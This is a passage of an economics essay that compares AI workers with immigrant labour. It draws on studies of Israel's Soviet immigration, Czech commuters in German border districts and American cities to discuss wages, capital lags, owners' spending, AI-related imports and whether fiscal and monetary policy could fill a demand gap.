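Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, cite an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running AI about threefold a year on benchmark tests. If this adds to the growth in capacity from new chips, the number of agents of a given ability that the world can run grows by

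4.6 × 3 = 13.8

times a year. Immigrants become more productive after they arrive too, but much more slowly. Eckstein and Weiss found that the quality of immigrant labour in Israel rose by 20% in five years.

The estimate of 13.8 is an upper limit on the growth of AI labour in practice. Companies also use chips to train new models, and many customers would rather have one better agent than several copies of last year's. Better agents often need more computing power, so part of the gain goes into quality. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely soon, especially for the long tasks that agents do. It expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, but it also expects those smaller models to match today's best quickly.

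A shortage of computing power wouldn't necessarily protect someone whose job today's AI could do. Even if the price of the newest model doubled, an employer could process invoices with a small model that costs less every year.

### How fast everything else grows

Ordinary capital in rich countries usually grows by a few per cent a year. Israel's rate of 7.2% after 1993 was exceptional, and its machinery briefly grew even faster. In 1994, investment in machinery reached 19% of the machinery stock. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, as Cohen and Hsieh assume, that stock grew by about 9% that year.

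To compare these rates, suppose AI does as much work today as 1% of the human workforce, is interchangeable with people, and shares their equipment. The table shows how wages change from today under the same production function as before.

| Years from now | AI labour grows 4.6-fold a year, equipment 3% | AI labour grows 4.6-fold, equipment 9% | AI labour grows 13.8-fold, equipment 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
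| 1 | −0.2% | +1.7% | −1.1% |
| 2 | −4.0% | −0.3% | −26% |
| 3 | −18% | −13% | −64% |

AI labour starts so small that multiplying it by 4.6 changes little in the first year. By the third year, it has far outgrown equipment, even if equipment grows as fast as Israeli machinery did at its peak. This calculation applies current growth rates for compute to Barnett's argument about factories and roads. Wages probably wouldn't follow the calculated paths for long, since people can move into work that AI doesn't do, and firms stop adding AI workers when they no longer pay for themselves. But the calculation suggests that stable wages now are weak evidence that equipment is keeping up.

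Robots count as both capital and AI workers, because their bodies are as slow to build as other machinery but their software can improve overnight. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, roughly the same as in 2023, and the number in use grew by 9%. If each robot replaced one person, it would take more than 60 years at that rate of production to build enough robots to replace 1% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, or about six years if production doubled every year.

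Price is unlikely to hold robots back. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot at $20,000, although it planned to have people remotely operate the robot for jobs the robot couldn't yet do. That price is far below the $533,000 or so that a robot equal to a person would have to cost for wages to rise in Trammell's model. The car industry makes around 90 million vehicles a year, so factories could make many robot bodies once robots could do enough to be worth buying. Until then, slow growth in the number of robots gives electricians and carers some protection that bookkeepers don't have.

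### Jobs from building AI

People have to build data centres before the AI that runs in them can do anyone's job. Goldman Sachs ties 319,000 extra construction jobs to data centres and counts 208,000 layoffs in the United States that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026. Those layoffs average about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million US layoffs of all kinds in an ordinary month.

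The difference between the two figures doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out firms that quietly stop hiring graduates. The people who lose office jobs are also mostly not the people who work in construction.

Construction jobs depend on how much compute firms build each year, while competition from AI depends on the total they have built so far. If firms added the same amount every year, the number of builders would stay level while the number of AI workers kept rising. If firms stopped building, the construction jobs would disappear, but the existing AI workers would remain. AI creates construction work before the new workers start, whereas immigration creates it after the newcomers arrive and need homes, as in Israel's housing boom of 1991 and 1992.

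### What it costs to equip an economy for AI

Lennox and Dixon, of the Centre of Policy Studies (CoPS) in Melbourne, calculate how much capital Australia would need once firms had fully adopted generative AI. Their simulation covers 45 industries and 97 occupations. Firms do each task with people alone, with people who use AI, or with equipment and AI but no people, whichever is cheapest. The scores for what AI can do in each occupation come from the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia.

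Firms end up using AI to help people with 47% of the tasks and to replace them in 9%. GDP rises by 29.8%, but consumption rises by only 16.2%. Lennox and Dixon think the rise in GDP might take about two decades.

| | Without generative AI | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, share of GDP | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 52.4% |

Consumption lags behind because the country has to devote more of its output to investment. Investment has to stay high because a larger stock of buildings and machines needs more replacement as it wears out. In Lennox and Dixon's breakdown, buildings, vehicles and other general capital contribute 12.3 percentage points of the rise in GDP, compared with 7.3 for the equipment that automated tasks need, although the paper emphasises the equipment. Firms whose staff get more done with AI also want more premises for them to work in.

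Even with the lower labour share, the figures imply that average pay rises by about 13%, less than half as much as output. Almost every occupation gains, but keyboard operators lose slightly. The results depend heavily on how many tasks AI is exceptionally good at, which nobody knows. Under different assumptions, GDP rises by between 18% and 46%.

The simulation has no capital lag because it compares two economies that have already fully adjusted, and investors supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed rate of return. Its results can still be used to estimate how fast capital would have to grow during the transition. Capital contributes 19.7 of the 29.8 percentage points and receives 40% to 48% of income, so the capital stock must grow by nearly half. Over 20 years, capital would have to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would. Israel managed about twice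 that for four years. If firms adopted AI in five years, capital would have to grow an extra 8 points a year, and people would spend much of that time working with too little capital. The true requirement is somewhat higher, because the simulation treats imported AI chips as a running cost and leaves them out of investment.

### When a delay protects wages

A shortage of compute protects pay if it slows the arrival of AI workers without slowing the supply of equipment. A delay in building factories that make memory chips for AI would do this, at least for people whose jobs need more computing than firms can spare. A shortage of electricity protects pay less, because factories need power too. If a data centre outbids a steelworks for a grid connection, the economy gains AI workers while the steelworkers go without new equipment.

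Delays in building ordinary equipment lower pay only once enough AI workers share that equipment. Governments that want to protect wages during the transition would therefore have reason to speed up permits for factories, laboratories and railways before the AI workforce is large enough for a shortage to reduce pay.

The protection is weakest where firms have already installed the chips for some other purpose. Suppose a new method suddenly let one H100's worth of computing power do one office worker's job. The chips that existed in January 2026 could then do the work of 15 million people, about 11% of US private-sector employment. AI companies could switch the chips to this work in weeks, whereas Israel took more than two years to add that share to its working-age population, and its immigrants took years more to move into skilled jobs.

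## Who buys the output when the new workers are not paid

Immigrants usually live where they work, so a town that gains 1,000 workers also gains 1,000 customers. That makes it hard to measure how much their spending protects other people's jobs. But in the early 1990s, thousands of Czechs worked in German border districts and spent most of their pay at home, which gives economists a rare chance to study what happens when new workers spend little locally.

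### Workers who went home every night

Germany opened these jobs to Czechs in January 1991 but didn't let them live in the country, so they commuted daily. Within 18 months they made up about 3% of everyone employed in the border region, and about 10% in the municipalities closest to the border. Half of them had no qualification beyond school, compared with about a quarter of the existing workforce.

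Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2016), in *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment*, compared municipalities at different distances from a border crossing, and with similar districts farther inland. For each percentage point that Czech commuters added to local employment, native wages were about 0.13% lower after three years and native employment about 0.9% lower. The commuters clustered near the crossings because the journey was shorter, so a local boom can't easily explain these results.

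For every 100 commuters who found work, almost 90 fewer local people had jobs in the area, so total employment barely grew. Fornaro and Wolf's model gives a similar result for a whole country. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, extra workers don't increase the number of jobs, because nobody buys more.

The lack of new customers may not be the only reason. Dustmann and his co-authors point out that the inflow was sudden and came to an area with little recent immigration, and that firms may have expected the scheme to be temporary and put off buying equipment. Any of these would hurt local workers, and the data can't separate their effects.

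*The Effects of Immigration on Places and People* (Stuhler, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025), a newer study of the same commuters, follows individual people instead of places (announced in idw's *Do Immigrants Take Natives' Jobs?*, December 2025). It again finds a large fall in native employment, of 0.87% for each percentage point of Czech employment. But people who already had a job were only 0.14 percentage points more likely to lose it, and that effect disappeared after five years. About 88% of the fall came from local people who would otherwise have started work in the area, according to the study's own summary, RFBerlin's *Immigration, Jobs and Wages*.

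The average wage in the region hardly changed, but only because it included fewer low-paid locals. Natives who kept working there earned 0.19% less for each percentage point of immigrant employment. Czechs made up 3% of the workforce, so the reduction was about 0.6%, over three years in which these natives' pay rose by about 19%.

Each worker's pay fell only slightly, but the fall was large relative to the extra labour, because so many locals stayed out that total labour hardly rose. Stuhler and colleagues calculate that pay fell by almost 2% for each 1% rise in total labour. In the simple production function with no new equipment, it would fall by only a third of 1%. A lack of new customers could explain part of the difference, because when more waiters and builders serve the same number of people, the prices of meals and houses fall too. But the estimate is imprecise because it comes from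 dividing by a very small rise in labour.

The newer study also casts doubt on the idea that natives adapt by switching jobs. Peri and Sparber found that American natives moved towards communication work when immigrants took manual jobs. In the German border region, the share of natives in complex jobs also rose, but the researchers found no sign that people had switched into them. Fewer locals entered routine jobs, and some school leavers began apprenticeships instead. If AI has the same effect, people with jobs may notice little while young people find fewer openings. That would fit the relative fall in young Americans' employment that Stanford researchers found in occupations exposed to AI.

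### Immigrants who were customers first

In Israel, by contrast, Soviet immigrants needed food, furniture and housing as soon as they arrived, but many took months to find work. Hercowitz and Yashiv built a model in which immigrants can enter the goods and labour markets at different times, then estimated one equation for native employment and another for the price of Israeli goods relative to foreign ones. They credit the immigrants' early spending with protecting native jobs for about a year.

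A slow search for work would also have delayed the competition for jobs, but it wouldn't have created extra demand for goods. People who haven't yet earned anything can buy goods only with their savings or with what others give or lend them. The Israeli government gave new arrivals money to live on.

Immigrants' spending can also support jobs for much longer than a year. Hong and McLaren (2015), in *Are Immigrants a Shot in the Arm for the Local Economy?*, model a town where people spend a share θ of their income on local services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals. In the model, service firms pay out all their revenue in wages, so if wages don't change, each new worker's spending supports θ jobs. They estimate θ at 0.83.

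The table applies this to 1,000 new workers. In the last two rows, AI systems do the work of 1,000 people, and their owners receive the pay those people would have earned.

| New workers | Share of their pay that goes on local services | Jobs this supports if wages don't change |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants who live in the town | 83% | 830 |
| Commuters who spend everything at home | 0% | 0 |
| AI, with local owners who spend 20 cents of an extra dollar | 17% | 166 |
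| AI, with owners who live elsewhere | 0% | 0 |

The other 170 immigrants have to find work with firms that sell to the rest of the world, which hire them only if wages fall a little. With commuters or AI, nearly all the adjustment has to come through lower wages and hiring by these firms.

Hong and McLaren then looked at census data for 219 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000. Every 1,000 new immigrants led to about 1,200 more local jobs, of which natives held about 865. About 62% of the jobs were in industries that serve local customers. An inflow equal to 10% of the local workforce raised pay by about 4% in industries that serve only local customers and lowered it by 1.7% in those that sell everywhere. If immigrants had expanded the local industries simply by making labour cheaper, pay there should have fallen. The changes were mostly in immigrants' own pay, and the effect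 on natives' pay was too small to distinguish from zero.

An immigration raid in 2008 showed the same process in reverse. The authorities jailed about 10% of the population of Postville, a small town in Iowa, and most of the businesses that served its Latino residents soon closed.

Some of the difference between the German districts and the American cities is probably due to the capital lag rather than to spending. The American data cover ten years at a time, long enough for firms to build new premises, whereas the German results are for the first three years.

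### From one town to a whole country

Neither result carries over directly to a national economy, because both partly reflect workers moving between areas, which cancels out in the national total. Hong and McLaren found that every 1,000 immigrants drew about 360 native workers from other parts of the United States, so some of a city's gain came at the expense of other places. In the German case, about a third of the fall in local employment was movement to and from jobs in other areas.

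Money that leaves a German border district may also return to another part of the country. A Czech builder who spent his German wages on a Volkswagen supported jobs in Wolfsburg. If he spent them on Czech furniture, the furniture maker could use the marks to buy German machines. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, also set one interest rate for the whole country. It would have had reason to cut that rate if businesses across Germany had lost customers, but not if the loss was limited to a few rural districts.

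For these reasons, local studies probably exaggerate the effect of missing customers on a national economy. They could also understate it, because a German who found no work near the border could move to Munich to look for a job, but moving wouldn't help if AI replaced workers everywhere at once.

### What owners do with an extra dollar

AI's owners spend some of their income. Imas assumed that they spend 20 cents of each extra dollar and that workers spend 90 cents, but actual spending depends heavily on how the money reaches people.

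Owners spend little of an unrealised gain on their shares. Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2020), in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, used records of Swedish households' shareholdings to measure this spending. When their shares rose in value, the wealthiest 30% of households spent about 3% of the gain, while the bottom half by wealth spent 23%. All groups spent much more of their dividends, which arrive as cash. Alpha Architect's article of the same title quotes an earlier draft of the paper, which estimated that rich and less rich households alike spent about 35% of additional dividends.

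Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimate that American shareholders spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth, which is close to the Swedish figure for the wealthy. They inferred this by comparing areas where people own a lot of shares with areas where they own few. When the market rose, employment grew faster in the areas with more shares, but only in industries that serve local customers.

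A figure of 3 cents seems to make Imas's 20 cents look generous, but it refers to wealth, not to yearly profit. Suppose AI permanently adds $100 a year to a company's profits, and investors value shares at 20 times profits. The shareholders become $2,000 richer, and at 3.2 cents per dollar they spend

2,000 × 0.032 = 64

dollars more each year. Their MPC from a lasting rise in profits is then 0.64, about three times what Imas assumed. This works only while investors believe the profits will last. It also means that the spending starts when investors first expect the profits, which may be years before AI replaces anyone. When the layoffs come, there may be no further boost from owners, because they have been spending the money for some time.

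The 0.9 for workers is also an assumption. It is plausible for people who lose a salary for good, since they have to cut their spending by almost as much as they lost once their savings run out. It is probably too high for well-paid office workers, who save more of each dollar and have more savings to live on.

### How much the richest households already buy

An economy that depends on spending by AI's owners may be less strange than it sounds if rich households already do most of the buying. In the best-known estimate, by Mark Zandi of the research firm Moody's Analytics, the top tenth of earners account for 49.2% of all consumer spending, the highest share since the data begin in 1989 (Bloomberg, *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending*, 2025). Other measures are about half that.

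| Source | Top tenth's share of spending | How it gets the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 49.2% (spring 2025) | Subtracts estimated saving from income |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey | 22.9% (2024) | Asks households what they spent |
| Experimental government series | 25.7% (2023) | Fits survey answers to national totals |

Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains why the estimates differ. Moody's infers spending from estimated saving, so any error in its estimate of what the rich save becomes an error in what they spend. The Bureau surveys people about their spending, but its survey captures less than 60% of the consumption in the national accounts, and surveys are likely to miss billionaires. The top tenth's share has also risen steeply since 2020 in Moody's figures, while in the experimental series it was 26.3% in 2000 and has hardly moved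 since. Zandi told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that he trusts the trend in his figures more than their level, but neither of the other two sources shows that trend.

Even the highest estimate is weak evidence that owners could replace workers as customers. The estimates rank people by income, and the top tenth includes many surgeons, managers and programmers who live on their salaries. If AI took over their work, some of the economy's biggest spenders would lose pay, which is where the Citrini scenario starts. None of these sources has the figures needed to separate spending from wages and spending from capital.

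### Moving a tenth of GDP from workers to owners

If AI moves 10% of GDP from workers to owners, as in Albrecht's example, and their MPCs are 0.9 and 0.2 respectively, as in Imas, consumption falls by 10% × (0.9 − 0.2), or 7% of GDP, before any knock-on effects. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, so this is about $2.1 trillion. The result depends heavily on the owners' MPC.

| What owners do with an extra dollar of profit | Owners' MPC | First-round fall in consumption | In a $30 trillion economy |
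|---|---|---|---|
| Hold it as a one-off paper gain | 0.03 | 8.7% of GDP | $2.6 trillion |
| Imas's assumption | 0.20 | 7.0% | $2.1 trillion |
| Receive it as dividends | 0.35 | 5.5% | $1.7 trillion |
| Expect it to last, with shares at 20 times profits | 0.64 | 2.6% | $0.8 trillion |

Technology firms plan to invest roughly $700 billion in data centres and chips in 2026, according to the trade site Mugglehead. That is about 2.3% of American GDP, which equals a third of the gap in the second row and most of the gap in the last. But firms are already spending this money, so it is part of today's demand and can't also make up for consumption lost in future. To fill a gap of 7% of GDP, AI investment would have to rise by that amount, to about four times its present level, and stay there for as long as owners kept saving.

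The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Over ten years, it would remove 0.7% of GDP from consumption each year. Consumption is about two thirds of GDP, so its growth would slow by around one percentage point a year, which most countries could tolerate. Over two years, the shift would remove about 5% of consumption each year, more than consumption grows even in a boom.

### How much of AI investment is demand for American work

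A data centre in Ohio supports fewer American jobs than you might expect from its price, because most of its chips come from Asia. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. A $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to both American investment and American imports, so its net effect on American GDP is zero.

Estimates of what AI adds to growth therefore vary widely. Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information technology, without subtracting imports. Goldman Sachs subtracted them and concluded that AI had added "basically zero" in 2025, according to Gizmodo. For early 2026, three economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached an estimate between the two, in a paper described in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Knightley, at the bank ING, calculated a figure for the second quarter without subtracting imports.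 Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, compares growth in investment with growth in imports for the third quarter.

| Period | Estimate by | Subtracts imports? | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | No | 92% of growth |
| 2025 | Goldman Sachs | Yes | About zero |
| First quarter of 2026 | Federal Reserve economists | Yes | 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points |
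| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | No | 50% of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Chinn | Yes | About zero |

In the first quarter of 2026, imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 percentage points off growth. AI would have added 1.18 points without those imports, so they cancelled 38% of the boost. If imports offset the same share of further AI investment, filling a gap of 7% of GDP would take extra investment of about 11% of GDP.

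Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimated that AI equipment made up 28% of all American imports in the third quarter and reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points. That quarter may overstate the drag. Investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to the first official estimate, reported in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026), but importers were also hurrying to beat a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that took effect on 4 December. In 2025, AI-related products were 23% of imports, according to Axios.

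Chinn adds that even the part that counts towards GDP may do little for other businesses, apart from the construction of data centres and power stations. A welder on a building site spends wages in the local café, whereas buying an imported server leads to very little further spending in the United States.

A contribution of zero to growth means that domestic demand from AI was no larger than in the quarter before, not that AI investment has stopped or is bad for the economy. But where the investment goes matters for Albrecht's argument that the savings of AI's owners come back as investment. At present, a large part of that spending creates demand in Taiwan and South Korea.

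### Countries that import AI

Most countries buy their AI from abroad, so the money they pay for it leaves the country, as the Czech commuters' wages did. Suppose a firm in Lima replaces clerks who together earned $100,000 a year with AI from an American company that costs $40,000 a year. The clerks had spent $90,000 of their wages. The firm's owners gain $60,000 and spend $12,000 of it, so consumption in Peru falls by $78,000.

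If a Peruvian company had supplied the AI, its owners would have spent $8,000 of the $40,000, and consumption would still have fallen by $70,000. Foreign ownership therefore makes little difference to consumption as long as owners save most of what they get. It makes more difference to the other $32,000, which a Peruvian owner might have invested at home and the government could have taxed.

Unlike the German border districts, Peru has its own currency, the sol. It has to pay for the AI in dollars, and if it can't earn enough of them, the sol falls. Peruvian fruit and clothing then become cheaper for foreigners, and demand for Peruvian labour recovers through exports. But imports, including the AI, become more expensive for everyone in Peru.

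Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, model an economy like this, using numbers typical of Latin America. In the model, formal firms, which follow labour law and pay taxes, can use AI from abroad. About half of all work is informal, such as street selling and odd jobs, and uses no AI. The country borrows from foreigners at an interest rate that rises with its debt.

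In the simulation, a 1% fall in the world price of AI raises wages, investment and formal employment if AI complements formal workers. If AI replaces them, formal firms need fewer people, and more people move into informal work. Nobody in the model is unemployed, but the newcomers to informal work sell mostly to local customers. As more people offer the same services, the price of those services relative to other goods falls, and so do earnings from them, unless customers have more to spend.

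The model can't show the kind of demand shortage Imas describes, because a single typical household receives all the income. In practice, the owners of formal firms and street vendors mostly belong to different households, so informal earnings could fall further than in the model.

These countries' exposure is uncertain. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs in Latin America but automate only 2% to 5%. AI agents have improved a great deal since then. Informal workers are less exposed, but their customers include many people with formal jobs.

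### Whether interest rates and budgets could fill a gap now

The United States doesn't have a shortage of customers today. Consumer spending grew at a yearly rate of 4.2% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to a report from *The Economist* quoted in Political Wire's *Americans Spend as if They Aren't Anxious About Costs* (2026). *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that spending stalled in October, but one flat month after a strong quarter is little evidence of a shortage. AI still does too small a share of all work for these figures to test Ford's argument.

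Some of the strength may come from AI's owners. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks that gains on shares are driving consumption, which would fit the estimate of 64 cents better than the estimate of 20 cents. It would also leave consumption exposed to the stock market. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors calculate that a 20% rise in share prices increases total pay by at least 1.7% within two years if the central bank doesn't respond. A 20% fall would presumably reduce pay by roughly as much, whether or not AI had replaced any workers by then.

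For now, the AI boom is adding to demand in an economy with little spare capacity. Baker reports that firms can't find construction workers and that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a yearly rate of 13.1%. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Core consumer prices, which leave out food and energy, rose 0.3% in October for the third month running, a pace of almost 4% a year. The Federal Reserve aims for 2%, so it has no reason to cut interest rates and may have to raise them.

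That would change if AI caused a slump. Lower spending would slow inflation, so the central bank could cut rates. Home building would probably respond most. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton expects it to suffer most from any rise in rates, and it is already weak, so it has room to recover. But home building is only around 4% of GDP. Even if it grew by half, the increase would fill less than a third of a gap of 7% of GDP. Lower rates would also raise share prices and weaken the dollar, which would help exports. Together these effects might be enough to fill a gap that opened over ten years, but I doubt they could fill one that opened in two.

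Public budgets could do more. A government that taxes owners and gives the money to people who have lost wages raises consumption by 70 cents for each dollar it moves, at MPCs of 0.2 and 0.9. To restore all the lost consumption it would have to move back the whole 10% of GDP, which is more than half of what the federal government now collects in taxes. If it borrowed instead, it would need to hand out less:

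7% / 0.9 = 7.8% of GDP

But that would more than double a federal deficit that was already about 6% of GDP in 2025.

Borrowing on that scale looks expensive at the moment. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in a year. Baker reports that most observers blame AI spending for the bulk of this rise, but he isn't sure they are right, because investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rates higher. In a slump caused by too much saving, though, AI's owners would be looking for somewhere to put their money, and the government could borrow from them at lower rates than today's.

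The government in Lima would find this harder. It can't easily tax the American company that took over the clerks' work, and foreign lenders charge it higher interest as its debt grows.
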